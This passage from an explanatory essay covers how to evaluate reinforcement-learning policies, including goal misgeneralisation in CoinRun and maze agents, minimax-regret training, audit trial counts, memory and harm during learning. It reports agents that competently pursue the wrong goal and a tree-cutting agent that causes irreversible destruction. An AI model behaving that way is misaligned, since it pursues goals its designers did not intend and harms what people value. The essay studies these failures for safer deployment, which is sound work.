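| Lacks the skills | 10 | 0 | falls into the first chasm |

The last two have the same test score and the same generalisation gap. *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings, shows an agent that dodges monsters all the way to the end but earns nothing when time runs out. Someone who saw only the returns could easily conclude that it had not learned to play.

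The random floor doesn't solve this problem, though a score far below it can be a clue. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. In training, another player often demonstrated the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced that player with one that took a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than random play, because each wrong sphere carries a penalty. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. But a score below the floor doesn't prove that an agent learned the wrong goal. Keshari's greedy Heist policies also scored below it, possibly just because they repeated their mistakes.

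Testers therefore need to record what the policy does as well as its return. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end without the coin. They also proposed a general measure that compares two explanations of a recorded path. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing a goal, and the other treats it as a device that reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule. If the return is low and the first explanation fits better, the measure classifies the failure as goal misgeneralisation.

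The researchers tried the measure on paths they had constructed themselves in a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal, while largely random paths had a 7% probability. Because the paths were constructed, this only checks that the measure works in simple cases. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

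Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally define this as being able to learn the task quickly with a little tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. Under this definition, an adaptation curve is evidence about why the zero-shot score was low. Rusu and colleagues' *Freeway* agent, for example, was almost useless in thick traffic at first but learned to cope with it much faster than an agent trained from scratch, so it had much of the necessary capability from the start. To show that it had pursued another goal, the researchers would also have needed to examine its behaviour before fine-tuning.

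### What determines the goal a policy learns

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward function is correct, because the training levels may not distinguish the intended goal from others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof does not predict which goal an agent will learn.

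Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question with 108 agents in small mazes. They trained some agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and others to reach one kind of object and then another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using three-quarters of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. They were right for 89.7% of those pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' maze agents followed colour, so neither feature reliably takes priority across environments and networks.

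Brown and Young also predicted agents' preferences from their training history alone. Their model has 57 parameters shared by all the agents, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training still made good predictions for agents with two. Such predictions might eventually help developers anticipate a wrong goal before deployment. So far, the evidence comes from one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each training history.

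### Training on the levels where a wrong goal is costly

The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the intended goal and its substitutes require different behaviour. A designer who suspects that an agent is ignoring the coin can move the coin, but nobody can list every substitute. Shah and colleagues warn about features that stay fixed during training. In their hypothetical example, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to arrange meetings in restaurants and keeps doing so when its user would prefer a video call.

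*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that finds such levels automatically. It calls a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is optimal for the substitute goal can do badly on the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the substitute goal then loses at most α in average training return. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible average may therefore produce a policy with the wrong goal. With α at 1%, for example, such a policy could average 0.99 in training and then fail on almost every level after deployment.

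Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best achievable return on a level and the policy's own return:

G(π; c) = max_π′ R(π′, M_c) − R(π, M_c).

*Minimax-regret* training seeks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. An adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. A policy that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of its way, so the adversary selects more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the minimax optimum, the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

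Training to improve the worst return, as EPOpt does, lacks this guarantee. An impossible level has zero regret, but its return is low whatever the agent does, so it can dominate this kind of training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary domain randomisation with several regret-based methods in three maze games. In two of the games, agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, 1% was enough. In the game where the cheese was usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal with 1% distinguishing levels. The most advanced method, which was also given the best achievable return on each level, succeeded in all three games even at 0.001%, the lowest non-zero fraction tested.

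When the best achievable return on a level was unknown, the methods estimated it from the highest return the agent had ever obtained there. This can fail when the agent has never played the level well, because its highest return is then little better than its current one, so the estimated regret is close to zero. In the game with keys and chests, one regret-based method using this estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

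The guarantee also assumes that the designer can train on levels that distinguish the goals and that the reward is correct on those levels. If no available level distinguishes the goals, there is no regret for an adversary to find.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) instead accepts that some situations will be unfamiliar. Its CoinRun agents try to recognise these situations and ask an expert what to do. This relies on the agent noticing that something has changed and on the expert responding in time. Timely expert help is easier to arrange for a parcel robot than for a car.

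### Auditing a policy that changes

An audit for high-stakes use is likely to be expensive, which is why Kirk and colleagues prefer a fixed policy, which needs only one audit, to a policy that may need another after every update.

A company that updates its policy every week and runs 299 trials each time runs 15,548 trials a year. By the failure-rate formula, a policy with a 1% failure rate would still pass each test about 5% of the time. To keep the chance of passing even one such policy during the year below 5%, the company would need 692 trials without a failure in each weekly test, or about 36,000 trials a year.

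Brown and Young's results show why it is risky to test only the newly trained behaviour, even though this would take less work. When they trained agents on one object and then on another, features of the first object continued to influence the agents' choices. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agents' preference for that feature and left the new feature with less influence. Further training can therefore teach the new behaviour without removing an older goal.

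An audit can also examine how a policy works. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained policies as decision trees, which a person can read. One tree solved its training grid, but reading it showed that it had not learned to reach the goal in general. Tests that moved the goal and the hazards confirmed this, and retraining on randomised grids fixed the problem. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but the agent got stuck in the altered grids, so it may equally have lacked the skill to reach the goal.

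Neural networks are harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the CoinRun screen influenced the value prediction. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but did not rule out that the coin mattered too. The researchers had to change the level to find out what the policy would do.

### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour even when its weights are fixed. For example, it can act differently on Friday because of what happened on Monday. The complete rule that turns histories into actions stays the same, so in principle one audit could cover it. But testers can only try a small sample of histories, and a long deployment will produce histories longer than any in the test.

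Earlier experiments show that test conditions can greatly affect an agent's performance. Akkaya and colleagues' robot hand failed more often after the simulated physics changed than after its memory was erased. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on what information the surrounding software retained for it.

An audit of such an agent must therefore include the memory system and the rule for resetting it. If the test erased the memory every hour, the deployed system should do the same, or its behaviour after the first hour is untested. If the agent will keep its memory for 100 episodes, one independent trial consists of all 100 episodes in a new environment. Showing that the chance of any failure during that period is at most 1% then takes about 300 trials, or 30,000 episodes.

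Memory also does not guarantee that an agent will correct its mistakes. The agent that followed another player to the wrong spheres could remember the sequence and received each penalty as an input. It had enough information to work out that the other player was wrong, but it kept following it.

### The case for letting a policy adapt

A fixed policy without memory cannot recover from a situation its designers did not foresee. If an unusual door makes it fail, it will probably fail at that door every day until someone replaces the policy. Akkaya and colleagues' robot hand, by contrast, regained some reliability after they disabled one of its joints in the middle of a trial.

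In a hypothetical example, a fixed robot and an adaptive robot each make 1,000 deliveries in every building. The fixed robot fails at every delivery in 1% of buildings and never fails in the others. The adaptive robot fails at its first 20 deliveries in 20% of buildings, then learns to avoid the problem. On average, the fixed robot has ten failures per building and the adaptive one has four. The adaptive robot is better if a failure means a late parcel, but the fixed robot is much safer if a single failure can injure someone, because it fails in one building in 100 instead of one in five.

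Whether people can undo the consequences of a failure matters as much as how quickly the agent learns. Kirk and colleagues expect that designers may sometimes have to trade some immediate performance for better learning later, or the reverse.

### Harm done while an agent is learning

Shah and colleagues built a small example of how learning can cause damage. An agent earns reward by cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns as it acts, and nobody resets the environment. At first it cuts so few trees that getting better at cutting always increases its reward. Once it becomes skilled, it usually cuts down every tree and then earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave enough trees standing. In versions where a cleared forest can never grow back, the agent still cuts down all the trees and cannot recover.

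A score taken only at the end of training would record success in the first version and omit the destruction along the way. The total reward would include the lost income but no other harm. A cleared forest earns no reward in this game, but neither does an untouched one, so if people value the trees for reasons other than income, the total reward does not measure what they lose.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose measuring harm against a *baseline value*, which is the expected return, according to the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys an agent. A policy can be far from optimal and still be above this baseline, in which case it has done some good. A result below the baseline is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

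The degree of harm is measured using a second reference point called *orthogonal value*, the value of a sequence of states unrelated to what people want. This is roughly the value that would remain without the benefits of past human activity. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that breaks a vase might lower the value to 99.9, while one that lowers it to 40 has undone 60% of those benefits. These reference values would be hard to calculate for a real building or city, but the definition covers harm that an ordinary return leaves out.

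An adaptation test can record some of this directly by reporting the worst episode, the number of failures before the agent reaches an acceptable level, and any damage that persists after a reset. A benchmark that restores the environment after each attempt cannot measure persistent damage. Developers can let an agent make its early mistakes in a simulator, but this only helps with problems the simulator contains.

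### What each kind of score justifies

The two kinds of score support different decisions about deployment, and each needs evidence that the score itself does not supply.

| Result | What it justifies believing | What needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High average return on held-out environments | the policy usually earns a high reward from the first episode in similar environments | how often it fails badly, and which goal it pursues |
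| No failures in 300 independent held-out environments | a first-episode failure rate below about 1% in similar environments | how it behaves in other conditions or over longer periods |
| High return after a fixed amount of practice | the agent, with its learning method and memory, can reach this level with that much practice | what its early mistakes cost, and whether it keeps its other skills |
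| High total return over the whole practice period | early losses did not outweigh later gains, as measured by the reward | rare disasters, and harm that the reward leaves out |

A zero-shot score is the relevant evidence when the first mistake could be serious or nobody can supervise learning. An adaptation score is more relevant when conditions vary too much to anticipate and early failures are minor and reversible.

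Developers can also combine the two approaches by deploying a fixed policy, collecting its experience, and using that to train a successor, which they test before deploying. Each version gets its own audit, but a robot that meets an unforeseen obstacle can't adapt to it until the next release.
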